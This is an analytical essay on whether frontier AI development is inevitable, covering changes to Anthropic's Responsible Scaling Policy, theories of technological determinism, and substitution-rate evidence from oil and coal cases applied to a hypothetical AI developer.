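The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level would require. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The test was whether the risk from Anthropic's own models was acceptable.

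Even this version had an exception for rivals' behaviour, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

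Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made the behaviour of rivals part of the policy's basic structure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

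Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. The old policy aimed for an acceptable level of risk from Anthropic's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society.

Anthropic must still estimate the absolute risk, the danger that remains after its safeguards, and publish the estimate in a Risk Report every three to six months. It has promised to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks other companies' models already pose. But a high absolute risk no longer settles whether Anthropic may go ahead. It may justify doing so partly by a "marginal risk analysis", which the policy defines as arguing that its systems'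 risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" makes the inevitability claim part of the definition. When Anthropic relies on this argument, it must also describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

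Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right and that some of Anthropic's were mistakes. He does not regard the new version as a reluctant retreat. Protecting a model from the best-resourced states, for instance, might have meant pausing for years. He also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement by creating pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had could have forced a very costly pause. This is a good perversity argument, because a safety rule that discourages a company from finding danger can do harm.

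Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet show convincingly that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then might look alarmist, while its rivals used the pause to recruit staff and raise money. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but does not want Anthropic to promise one in advance.

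The critics' main complaint is about trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements between companies harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Yet Habryka also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz agrees that it is better to break a promise openly and early than quietly once it becomes inconvenient. So the critics he quotes mostly want Anthropic to accept the consequences of breaking its promise, rather than to keep the old rules just because it had promised to.

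Mowshowitz also objects that competitors' behaviour will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only when its contribution to the danger would be small. Mowshowitz reads the new version as allowing the company to reach dangerous capabilities first. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost to itself.

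Parts of the policy count against that reading. Besides its promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the danger and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. But both promises apply only when Anthropic has good information about rivals, which it says it will lack in many cases. Neither applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Missing safeguards were a reason to stop under the 2023 policy, but under this one Anthropic is released from its promises to wait if it lacks information about rivals, although it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

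GovAI was at first rather negative about the update but later became more favourable. It saw three options for a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. It prefers the third, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But the temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify a decision. GovAI also suggests promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. It argues that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

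### When rivals belong in the argument

Anthropic is right that rivals affect the total risk. Suppose that Marlow and a less careful competitor both sell models that find security flaws, and that the chance of a serious attack on hospitals this year is 10 per cent. If Marlow withdraws, its customers move to the competitor and the chance rises to 12 per cent. An attack is just as bad for a hospital whichever company's model was used, so on these figures a good safety policy has to take the competitor into account. A policy that considered only the harm from Marlow's own model would require Marlow to withdraw, which would put patients in more danger.

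The conclusion depends on the figures. If most of Marlow's customers would not switch, withdrawing might lower the chance to 7 per cent, and Marlow should withdraw. The comparison also shows only that 10 per cent is better than 12, not that a 10 per cent chance is acceptable, which is what the former employee was asking about.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies use it at once. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, although the five models together create all of it. Like the replacement claim, the calculation can be right for each company and still be no argument against a law covering all five.

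Changing the question is therefore sound when a developer has evidence about what its rivals would do, has weighed going ahead against both coordinated restraint and stopping alone, and still says how dangerous its own product is. It should also be able to say under what circumstances the comparison would favour stopping. The change avoids the objection when the developer merely assumes that rivals will fill the gap, uses their behaviour to oppose a rule that would bind them too, or reaches the same decision whatever it finds. For example, Marlow might argue that it must build to keep its lead if its rivals are behind, and to catch up if they are ahead.

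By these standards, Anthropic's policy does better than most of what the senators heard. The company has to publish its estimate of the absolute risk, and when it cites its rivals as a reason, it has to say what it knows about them. The policy is weakest on the circumstances that would make Anthropic stop. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this gives no indication of when to expect a pause. Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, but he has kept the document private.

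## Does technology follow a fixed course?

In January 2026 Amodei said that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He could be right only if inventions lead to further inventions more or less regardless of what people decide. Historians and philosophers call this kind of view technological determinism. The term covers both the claim that technology develops by its own logic and the claim that it determines the shape of society. Karl Marx made the second claim when he wrote that hand-mills produce a society of feudal lords and steam-mills a society of industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, treats this remark as the start of the modern debate.

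Somebody who says AI is coming whatever anyone does needs only the claim about how technology itself develops. Even if AI is bound to arrive, people could still be free to decide who owns it and what they use it for.

### Heilbroner's sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which a society has to master the hand-mill before it can build a steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. Technology rarely leaps ahead; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology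 will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question and that his evidence made the idea plausible but did not prove it.

He thought limits on knowledge and industrial skill produced the sequence. People can hardly build what nobody understands, and even when they understand a machine, they may lack the skill to make it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in ancient times, but a useful one needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed in the nineteenth century partly because other industries could not yet supply what it needed. A country acquires such industries slowly, as it accumulates capital.

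These constraints are good reasons to think that a technology cannot come early, but they don't show that it must come at all. Nobody could have trained a large AI model in 1950, because the chips did not exist. That doesn't mean people who had chips were bound to train one. In his remark about the transistor, Amodei treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Heilbroner was more careful, limiting his claim to societies that want to develop and apply productive technology and denying that anyone could draw up a timetable of discoveries. A fixed order of discoveries, on dates nobody can predict, supports the claim that someone will build AI eventually, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if a particular company stopped this year.

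Heilbroner qualified his argument further, writing that rewards and public policy partly determine where technology advances, and that a new machine must suit the society that receives it. His example was manufacturing with interchangeable parts. The French introduced it first and the English did so later, independently, but it did not become established in either country because governments showed little interest and markets offered little encouragement. It succeeded in America, where labour was expensive, there were no guild traditions and the government supported it. France and England therefore abandoned a technique that, by Heilbroner's own test of simultaneous invention, should have been on technology's main path of advance.

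He concluded that determinism is a feature of a particular period. Under modern capitalism, and under early forms of socialism that aim to maximise production, technical change seems to happen by itself because the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had much more control over technology. *Pacing the Frontier* similarly complains that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development. On this view, technology appears unstoppable because the means of controlling it are undeveloped, so its apparent inevitability is a poor reason not to develop them.

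### Ellul, and three kinds of determinism

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was more pessimistic. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he wrote about "technique", his term for any method people adopt for its efficiency, in advertising or administration as much as in engineering. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods is more efficient, nobody really chooses between them. Similarly, when surgeons become able to perform a new operation, it simply becomes part of surgery. New techniques also create problems that people solve with more techniques, so the system grows without anyone directing it. He called it autonomous because he thought morality and politics no longer controlled it.

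Ellul thought people were physically able to refuse a technology but had stopped judging methods by any standard except efficiency, and he hoped that recognising this might free them. But efficiency alone rarely settles a choice. One nuclear reactor may produce cheaper electricity while another is less likely to melt down, and engineers cannot say which is more efficient until someone decides how much safety is worth.

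In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three ideas that writers had been calling determinism. On the normative account, a society lets technology govern it by replacing political and ethical judgement with efficiency and productivity. On the unintended-consequences account, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or can fully control. On the nomological account (from the Greek word for law), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future course, to which society must adapt. Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism, because the other two depend on what people value or fail to foresee.

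Ellul's theory is mostly normative, and Heilbroner's is a cautious version of nomological determinism. The difference matters for the inevitability claim because only nomological determinism would make refusal pointless, and it has the least evidence behind it. If a society has handed its decisions over to engineers and markets, it can in principle take them back. If people cannot foresee what a technology will do, that may be a reason for more caution, but it doesn't show that they have to build it.

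The normative kind can also sustain itself. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable, and connects that belief with "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley principle that inventors should not need approval in advance. Voters who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to demand a say in it, so nobody tests whether they could have stopped it.

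### What simultaneous invention proves

Heilbroner's best evidence was simultaneous discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, does not depend on any single inventor, and cannot be known in advance. The last point is in tension with Heilbroner's belief that technology is predictable.

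The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so historians need a special explanation for those that only one person made. One explanation is that once somebody publishes a discovery, nobody else has a reason to make it again. Henry Cavendish's case is a kind of natural experiment, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists later made them again.

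Merton (1963) also said, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators take up the problem. They may do so because of developments within the science or because society needs an answer. People who cite simultaneous invention to show that nobody can stop a technology usually consider the knowledge and tools but overlook the number of investigators, which depends on salaries, grants, laws and prestige.

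In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a model that shows how much the number of investigators matters. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. If each apple is a possible discovery, there can be hundreds of simultaneous discoveries while more than a third of the possible discoveries remain unmade.

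The same model gives a rough estimate of how replaceable an individual is. If one of the thousand people stays at home, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody else reaches for the apple that person would have taken. With only a hundred people reaching, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. Unlike the blindfolded people in the model, real researchers crowd around the most valuable problems, which makes replacement more likely for an obvious prize, such as a more capable AI model, and less likely for an obscure one. They can also try again the following year, so a discovery that nobody makes this year may still be made later.

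The time before someone else makes the same discovery or invention varies enormously. Gray was hours behind Bell with the telephone, but Ogburn and Thomas also counted Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which Mendel presented in 1865 and three other scientists rediscovered only in 1900. They also listed a principle of hydrostatics found by Archimedes in antiquity and by Simon Stevin around 1600. All three cases support the claim that someone else would have found it anyway, so a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model also needs to know how soon someone else would build one.

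The list also has a selection problem. It contains only things that people were trying to discover or were glad to have discovered, so it omits possible inventions that nobody pursued. It is good evidence that single inventors are replaceable when many others are already trying, but it cannot show that a society is unable to decline a technology. Declining one means paying fewer people to work on it or forbidding everyone to do so, whereas nearly every case on the list comes from a field where people were free to go ahead and stood to gain fame or money.

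### Bicycles and missiles

Historians who study particular machines closely tend to find more choice than Heilbroner did. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to introduce an approach called the social construction of technology. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the penny-farthing, was fast and dangerous. Athletic young men liked it for both reasons, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argued that it made no sense to ask whether the machine worked without saying for whom. They called this "interpretative flexibility" and held that a design becomes fixed only when the groups that matter agree on what problem it should solve.

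The air-filled tyre shows how such an agreement can come about. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem, and many of them laughed at it. Then riders with air tyres began winning races. Racers now wanted the tyre for speed, while other riders wanted it for comfort, and it helped the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle replace the penny-farthing. The people who built and bought the earlier designs did not see them as steps towards the modern bicycle, though it is easy to arrange them that way in hindsight.

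The bicycle example is weaker evidence against determinism than it first appears. The penny-farthing's pedals turned its front wheel directly, so the wheel had to be huge to carry the rider far with each turn. A chain and gears removed that need. A determinist can reply that once manufacturers could make good chains, a safer machine that was just as fast was going to win, regardless of people's arguments about bicycles. Pinch and Bijker showed that people's purposes decided what counted as a better bicycle, but they didn't show that a very different bicycle could have won.

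Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), makes a stronger case because it compares organisations that had similar technology but different aims. MacKenzie found that accuracy improved where institutions wanted it and paid for it, although the steady improvement of American missiles over decades could look like the natural course of the technology. The Air Force wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy at first wanted its submarines to be able to retaliate against cities, which required much less accuracy. Airlines used related navigation equipment, and once it was accurate enough to guide an airliner to its destination, manufacturers concentrated on making it cheaper and more reliable.

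So the physics of gyroscopes did not lead every user to seek ever greater accuracy. MacKenzie concluded that a technical path lasts because organisations expect it to last and invest accordingly, and that it can end if they stop. Something similar may be true of AI. Developers build larger data centres because they expect larger models to be more capable. The resulting models do improve as expected, just as the missiles became more accurate, but neither improvement would have happened without the money.

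### Path dependence

A technology can also become hard to avoid because of an accident early in its history. Economists call this path dependence, and the economist Brian Arthur gave a simple model of it in the 1980s. For example, suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half the customers get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get 8 from A and 10 from B. The benefit of each technology also rises by 0.1 for every customer who has already adopted it, perhaps because more engineers know how to repair it.

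At first, each customer chooses the technology they prefer. But customers arrive in random order, and sooner or later chance will give one technology a lead of more than 20. The leader's extra usefulness then exceeds 2, the full difference in taste, so even customers who prefer the other technology choose the leader. Every later customer adds to the lead. Since A and B had equal chances at the start, nobody could have predicted the winner, and a person acting alone can't change it afterwards.

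The economic historian Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the choice of nuclear reactor design was path dependent. The United States Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and that experience gave the design a head start in civilian power stations, where it came to dominate. It is hard to establish whether another design would have been better, because nobody gave the alternatives the same money and practice. Most claims about path dependence face this difficulty, and critics have argued that the market often picked the better design.

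If Cowan is right, water-cooled reactors came to look inevitable but were not. The history also suggests that restraint is easiest early on. Once the lead exceeds 20, a single customer can no longer tip the balance, although a government or a large group of buyers acting together still could. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths of technological development are viable than people tend to assume. But such societies often had little contact with one another, whereas modern companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their technologies have fewer chances to diverge.

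### Momentum and drift

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, sought a position between determinism and social construction. He argued that society shapes a technological system most when the system is young. As the system grows, it acquires factories, trained specialists, suppliers, laws and investors, and it increasingly shapes society in turn. He called the result technological momentum. A system with momentum resembles an autonomous force, but its momentum comes entirely from people, and enough pressure can still change its direction.

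Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure, and the war greatly expanded the business. When the war ended, the company looked for other uses for its engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, after BASF had become part of IG Farben, the synthetic petrol was far too expensive to compete with oil. The firm kept going with it, and in December 1933 it signed an agreement under which the Nazi government guaranteed the price. Hughes thought that the technology's momentum had helped draw the company towards the regime.

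Chemistry did not require Germany to make petrol from coal, but IG Farben had invested so much in the process that it had strong reasons to find a customer, and it found one in the Nazi government. Frontier AI developers have committed enormous sums to chips and data centres, and their investors expect a return. On Hughes's account, we should expect these developers to find stopping harder every year, and to attribute the difficulty to the nature of technology when much of it comes from their own commitments.

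In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) took seriously the widespread feeling that technology is out of control, without supposing that machines have a will of their own. Winner, a political theorist, described a "drift" in which the unintended effects of many separate innovations together change how everyone lives. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. An agency that exists to build dams, for instance, may keep looking for more rivers to dam. Winner compared modern societies to Victor Frankenstein, who makes a creature in Mary Shelley's novel and then runs away from it. He thought that these societies bring powerful technologies into the world and then take little interest in what becomes of them.

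Winner also thought that social constructionists gave people too much credit. In a 1993 essay he objected that they study the groups that help shape a technology and tend to leave out those with no voice, who may have to live with the results. The hospitals that might suffer from Marlow's model are in that position. The technology may seem inevitable to them, although Marlow's directors could have decided otherwise.

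### Competition as a selector

*Dilemmas of Determinism* traces part of the long disagreement between philosophers and historians of technology to the scale at which they work. A historian who reads one company's minutes sees people arguing and changing their minds, while someone who compares whole civilisations over five centuries sees firearms, steam engines and electricity spreading almost everywhere.

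In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described several "scope conditions", the circumstances in which a theory holds, and gave the most prominence to scale. Determinist claims can be right about large groups over long periods, and constructionist claims can be right about small groups over short ones. To explain the large-scale pattern, Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. States and firms compete, and those that adopt more effective weapons and production methods tend to conquer, outsell or outlast the others. The survivors also copy one another. Over time, this competition keeps a society's technology and institutions within narrow limits, even if nobody likes the result.

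This is a better basis for the inevitability claim than an inner logic of machines, because it explains why a technology might spread despite widespread misgivings without assuming that anyone has stopped thinking. Dafoe treats it as one case of a wider theory in which some pressure selects among technologies. The result looks like Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle when the pressure comes from what different groups of cyclists want, and like determinism when it comes from war and trade.

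The mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real advantage and competition is severe enough that those who do without it suffer. Japan's rulers could restrict firearms for generations partly because they faced no serious foreign threat. Competition also needs enough time to have this effect. A firm that falls a year behind may lose customers and still recover, so selection over centuries is weak evidence of whether a company or a country could survive a delay of a few months. Finally, the competitors must be free to compete. Companies bound by the same law, or states bound by an agreement they can verify, face much less pressure to copy the most reckless among them.

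AI meets some of these conditions very well. It promises both military and economic advantages, and the strongest competitors are states with no government above them. But a theory about the average result of many contests is a weak guide to what five or six frontier developers will do over two years. Selection also cannot correct a mistake that nobody survives. Competition removed poorly armed armies because better-armed neighbours were there to defeat them, but if the first uncontrolled superintelligence destroyed everyone, no careful rival would be left to benefit. Dafoe's mechanism might therefore explain why states would build such a system, but it doesn't show that building it would help them. Leaders who understood this would have a reason to look for a way out of the competition.

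### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the broadest of these claims. It holds that unless development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain all possible "important basic capabilities", such as the ability to travel to other stars or to build superintelligence. It does not cover every gadget that someone could make.

The argument for the conjecture is that there are only so many important capabilities, and a civilisation that keeps looking for ways to obtain them has an unlimited number of attempts. It doesn't matter which company or country succeeds, or in which century, so the conjecture would still be true if humanity built superintelligence in the year 5000, after three thousand years of research into how to do it safely.

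The conjecture also applies only if development does not cease, and either a catastrophe or a lasting worldwide decision to stop could end development. The case is harder if a government bans one dangerous line of research and allows the rest. Bostrom speaks of development efforts in general, so the conjecture implies that people would eventually reach the forbidden capability anyway, perhaps by another route or after the ban lapsed. That is plausible over thousands of years, because the ban would have to hold every year. If the chance of a breach were 1 per cent a year, a ban would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But a ban that lasted a century would still be a great success for anyone who wants time to make a technology safe.

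Bostrom himself thought policy could still be useful if the conjecture were true. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, since the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive. He also found it odd that scientists protest proposed funding cuts to a risky field by saying the work will go ahead elsewhere, yet hardly any of them object that a proposed increase would be wasted because researchers abroad would have done the same work anyway.

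### What a forecast of general AI assumes

A developer who says that artificial general intelligence is coming soon needs more than Bostrom's conjecture. Fisher and Severini say such a forecast must assume three things: that intelligence is possible without biology and we could recognise it, that patterns from technology's long history still hold, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think takes something closer to faith than to science.

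To examine the assumption about exponential growth, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that new ideas have to overcome. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. Each advance makes the next one easier, as believers in an intelligence explosion expect, only if innovations grow faster. Past growth does not show which case applies. Fisher and Severini cite 2020 findings that research productivity halves about every thirteen years across many fields.

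Sceptics have also misread growth curves. The forecaster Theodore Modis has long argued that growth that looks exponential will flatten into an S-shape. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. When Fisher and Severini wrote, the figure for the United States was about 92 per cent and still rising. An S-curve looks much like an exponential curve until it begins to flatten, and early data can't show when that will happen.

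Forecasters who claim only that general AI is likely have often relied on surveys of experts, as Bostrom did in 2014. Fisher and Severini point out that fewer than a third of the experts replied to one of these surveys, and that people who answer questions about when such AI will arrive probably already take the idea seriously. They also discuss *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of company heads. Only the first explanation supports inevitability in the strict sense, because taxes, laws and liability can change costs and incentives.

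Fisher and Severini set too high a standard in places. A prediction of general AI within five years requires only that progress in AI continue for five more years, even if farming and medicine stagnate. It does not require a law like Kurzweil's, which governs technology since the Big Bang. Whether a machine has intelligence in the philosophers' sense also matters little if it can do the work. Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI progress had sped up drastically because AI was helping to build its successors, as one would expect if innovations were outrunning bottlenecks in that field.

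The case that powerful AI will come soon is therefore stronger than it was when they wrote. But the evidence comes from companies that are spending as much as they can to build it. Fisher and Severini think that if general AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

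## If one developer stops, how much do others replace?

Marlow's directors want to know what will happen next month if they don't release their model, and theories about centuries of competition are little help with that. They need the substitution rate, the share of a withdrawn activity that other actors make up. People who say "someone else will build it" usually assume a rate of 100 per cent, and people who urge a company to stop sometimes write as if it were zero. Economists' central estimates of the rate for oil are a little over half.

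### The market formula

Suppose buyers use 1,000 barrels of oil a day and one supplier withdraws 9 of them. The price rises, so buyers use less and other suppliers pump more, until these two changes add up to 9 barrels. The split between the two changes depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. It is negative because they buy less, and d is its size. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the other suppliers raise their output for the same price rise.

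Let d be 0.3 and s be 0.6. If the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers use 3 fewer barrels, and the other suppliers, who produce nearly all the oil, pump about 6 more. Together, these changes make up for the 9 withdrawn barrels, so the price rises no further. The other suppliers have replaced two thirds of the withdrawn oil, and the remaining third is no longer burned.

The same reasoning works for any values of d and s. If the price rises by p per cent, buyers cut their use by d × p per cent of the market and other suppliers add s × p per cent. These two changes add up to the amount withdrawn, so consumption falls by d/(d + s) of that amount. Other suppliers replace the rest, so the substitution rate is s/(d + s).

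Other suppliers replace all the withdrawn output only if buyers ignore the price completely (d is zero) or if those suppliers will produce any amount at the existing price (s is infinite). In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) consider both conditions implausible for oil. They also point out that a withdrawal has no effect if the well was about to close anyway. The same caution applies to a company that announces it is holding back a product it could not have sold.

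The formula is most accurate when the supplier that leaves is small. If a supplier with a quarter of the market leaves, only the other three quarters can respond, and with the same elasticities the substitution rate falls from 67 to roughly 60 per cent. This matters for AI because a handful of companies do most of the frontier work.

The replacement may also be more or less harmful than what it replaces. Prest and colleagues account for this by multiplying the substitution rate by the emissions of the replacement oil and comparing the result with the emissions of the oil withdrawn. In the example, where others replace two thirds of the oil, the replacement would have to emit one and a half times as much per barrel to cancel the benefit of the withdrawal. Developers who say that a rival would build the same thing "less responsibly" rarely say how much less responsibly. If competitors' models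 would replace two thirds of the use of Marlow's model, withdrawing it makes matters worse only if each use of a competitor's model is more than one and a half times as dangerous.

### Estimates for oil

Prest and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity for crude oil, which average 0.33 in size, and nine of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42. These averages give a substitution rate of 56 per cent, while combining the most extreme estimates gives rates from 32 to 82 per cent. To allow for this uncertainty, Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and kinds of oil, and total emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of them.

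Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, asked what would happen if Norway, which then produced about 2 per cent of the world's oil, pumped less. They set both elasticities at 0.5, which would make the substitution rate 50 per cent. Their main model also lets OPEC, the group of large oil exporters, choose its output to maximise its income, which raises the rate to about 55 per cent. After allowing for some buyers switching to coal and gas, and for the emissions from extraction, they found that world emissions would fall by 0.35 tonnes for every tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil Norway left in the ground.

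The result depends heavily on what OPEC does. If OPEC kept its output fixed, the saving would rise to 0.49 tonnes. If it kept the price fixed instead, it would fill almost the entire gap and the saving would be 0.005 tonnes. One large rival that fills every gap can therefore make the replacement claim true, however the smaller rivals behave.

But restraint can be worthwhile even when the substitution rate is high. Fæhn and colleagues concluded that Norway should make about two thirds of a given cut in world emissions by pumping less oil and the rest by burning less at home. Other producers would replace most of the oil, but closing ageing fields that earned little profit was cheap enough to be worth doing anyway.

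Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute studied a proposal to stop issuing and renewing fossil fuel leases on US federal land. *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels* (Mikulka, 2018) quotes Erickson as saying that each barrel of American oil left undeveloped would cut world consumption by about half a barrel. Erickson and Lazarus estimated that the policy would reduce emissions by 280 million tons in 2030. US government analyses had often assumed that other producers would cancel most or all of the benefit.

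The answer depends greatly on other countries. SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers, estimates a net saving in 2030 of as little as 4 million tonnes if the United States and other countries do little else about climate change. The saving could be as much as 210 million tonnes if fossil fuel supplies are shrinking and cheap renewable energy is widely available. So a substitution rate estimated while everyone else is expanding is a poor guide to what would happen if others were holding back too.

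All these figures come from models, because if a well in New Mexico closes and another producer pumps more as a result, nobody can trace the increase to the closure. The direction of the effect is well founded, since it requires only that buyers respond to prices, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### "Another mine will open" in court

The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) judged a replacement claim in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill for coking coal, which is used to make steel. Over its life, the mine and its coal would have emitted at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company's economist argued that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The economist said emissions would then be at least as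 high, and possibly higher, because Australian mines operated under some of the strictest environmental standards in the world.

Brian Preston, the chief judge, rejected this for lack of evidence. Whether a foreign mine would replace the coal depended on supply, demand and price differences, and the company had not shown what effect these would have. Approval of a new mine in India or Indonesia was not inevitable either, since those countries might follow Australia's example and refuse. Preston cited a 2017 case in which an American appeals court had rejected a similar claim. The US Bureau of Land Management had said that refusing to lease land for coal mining would make no difference because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. The appeals court found no support for this in the agency's records, and called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of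 supply and demand.

Preston also thought the defence was illogical, reasoning that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because someone else might cause it. This moral objection would hold even if the substitution rate were 100 per cent.

Preston's findings of fact are less favourable to the mine's opponents than they first appear. He accepted that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could supply the coking coal that steelmakers needed, which helped to defeat the argument that mining would move to countries with lower standards. But if those mines produced more, they would also replace much of the coal from Rocky Hill, and Preston still held that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. The two findings are compatible only if the other mines would not fully replace the lost output, and he didn't estimate how much they would replace.

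The case is therefore good authority for making the company prove its replacement claim, but weak evidence of the true replacement rate. Preston said the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were enough to justify refusing it, and treated the emissions as a further reason. Still, according to the legal commentary *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's planning commission rejected another large coal mine, the Bylong project, on similar climate grounds that September.

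### From barrels to months

When a developer stops doing research, the main effect is a delay, because another laboratory usually makes the same discoveries later. This differs from oil, which is never burned if it stays in the ground for good. The useful measure for research is therefore how long the delay lasts.

For illustration, suppose that the pace of AI progress is proportional to the square root of total effort (the researchers and computers working on it). Progress then grows more slowly than effort, because teams duplicate each other's work and take the easiest ideas first. If a developer with a quarter of the effort stops, the square root of the remaining 0.75 is about 0.87, so the field slows by about 13 per cent. Work that would have taken two years takes nearly four months longer. Rivals' reactions, which this calculation leaves out, could shorten or lengthen the delay.

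| What happens after the developer stops | Effort remaining | Fall in the pace of progress | Delay to two years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 75% | 13% | 3.7 months |
| Half its staff and computers go to rivals | 87.5% | 6% | 1.7 months |
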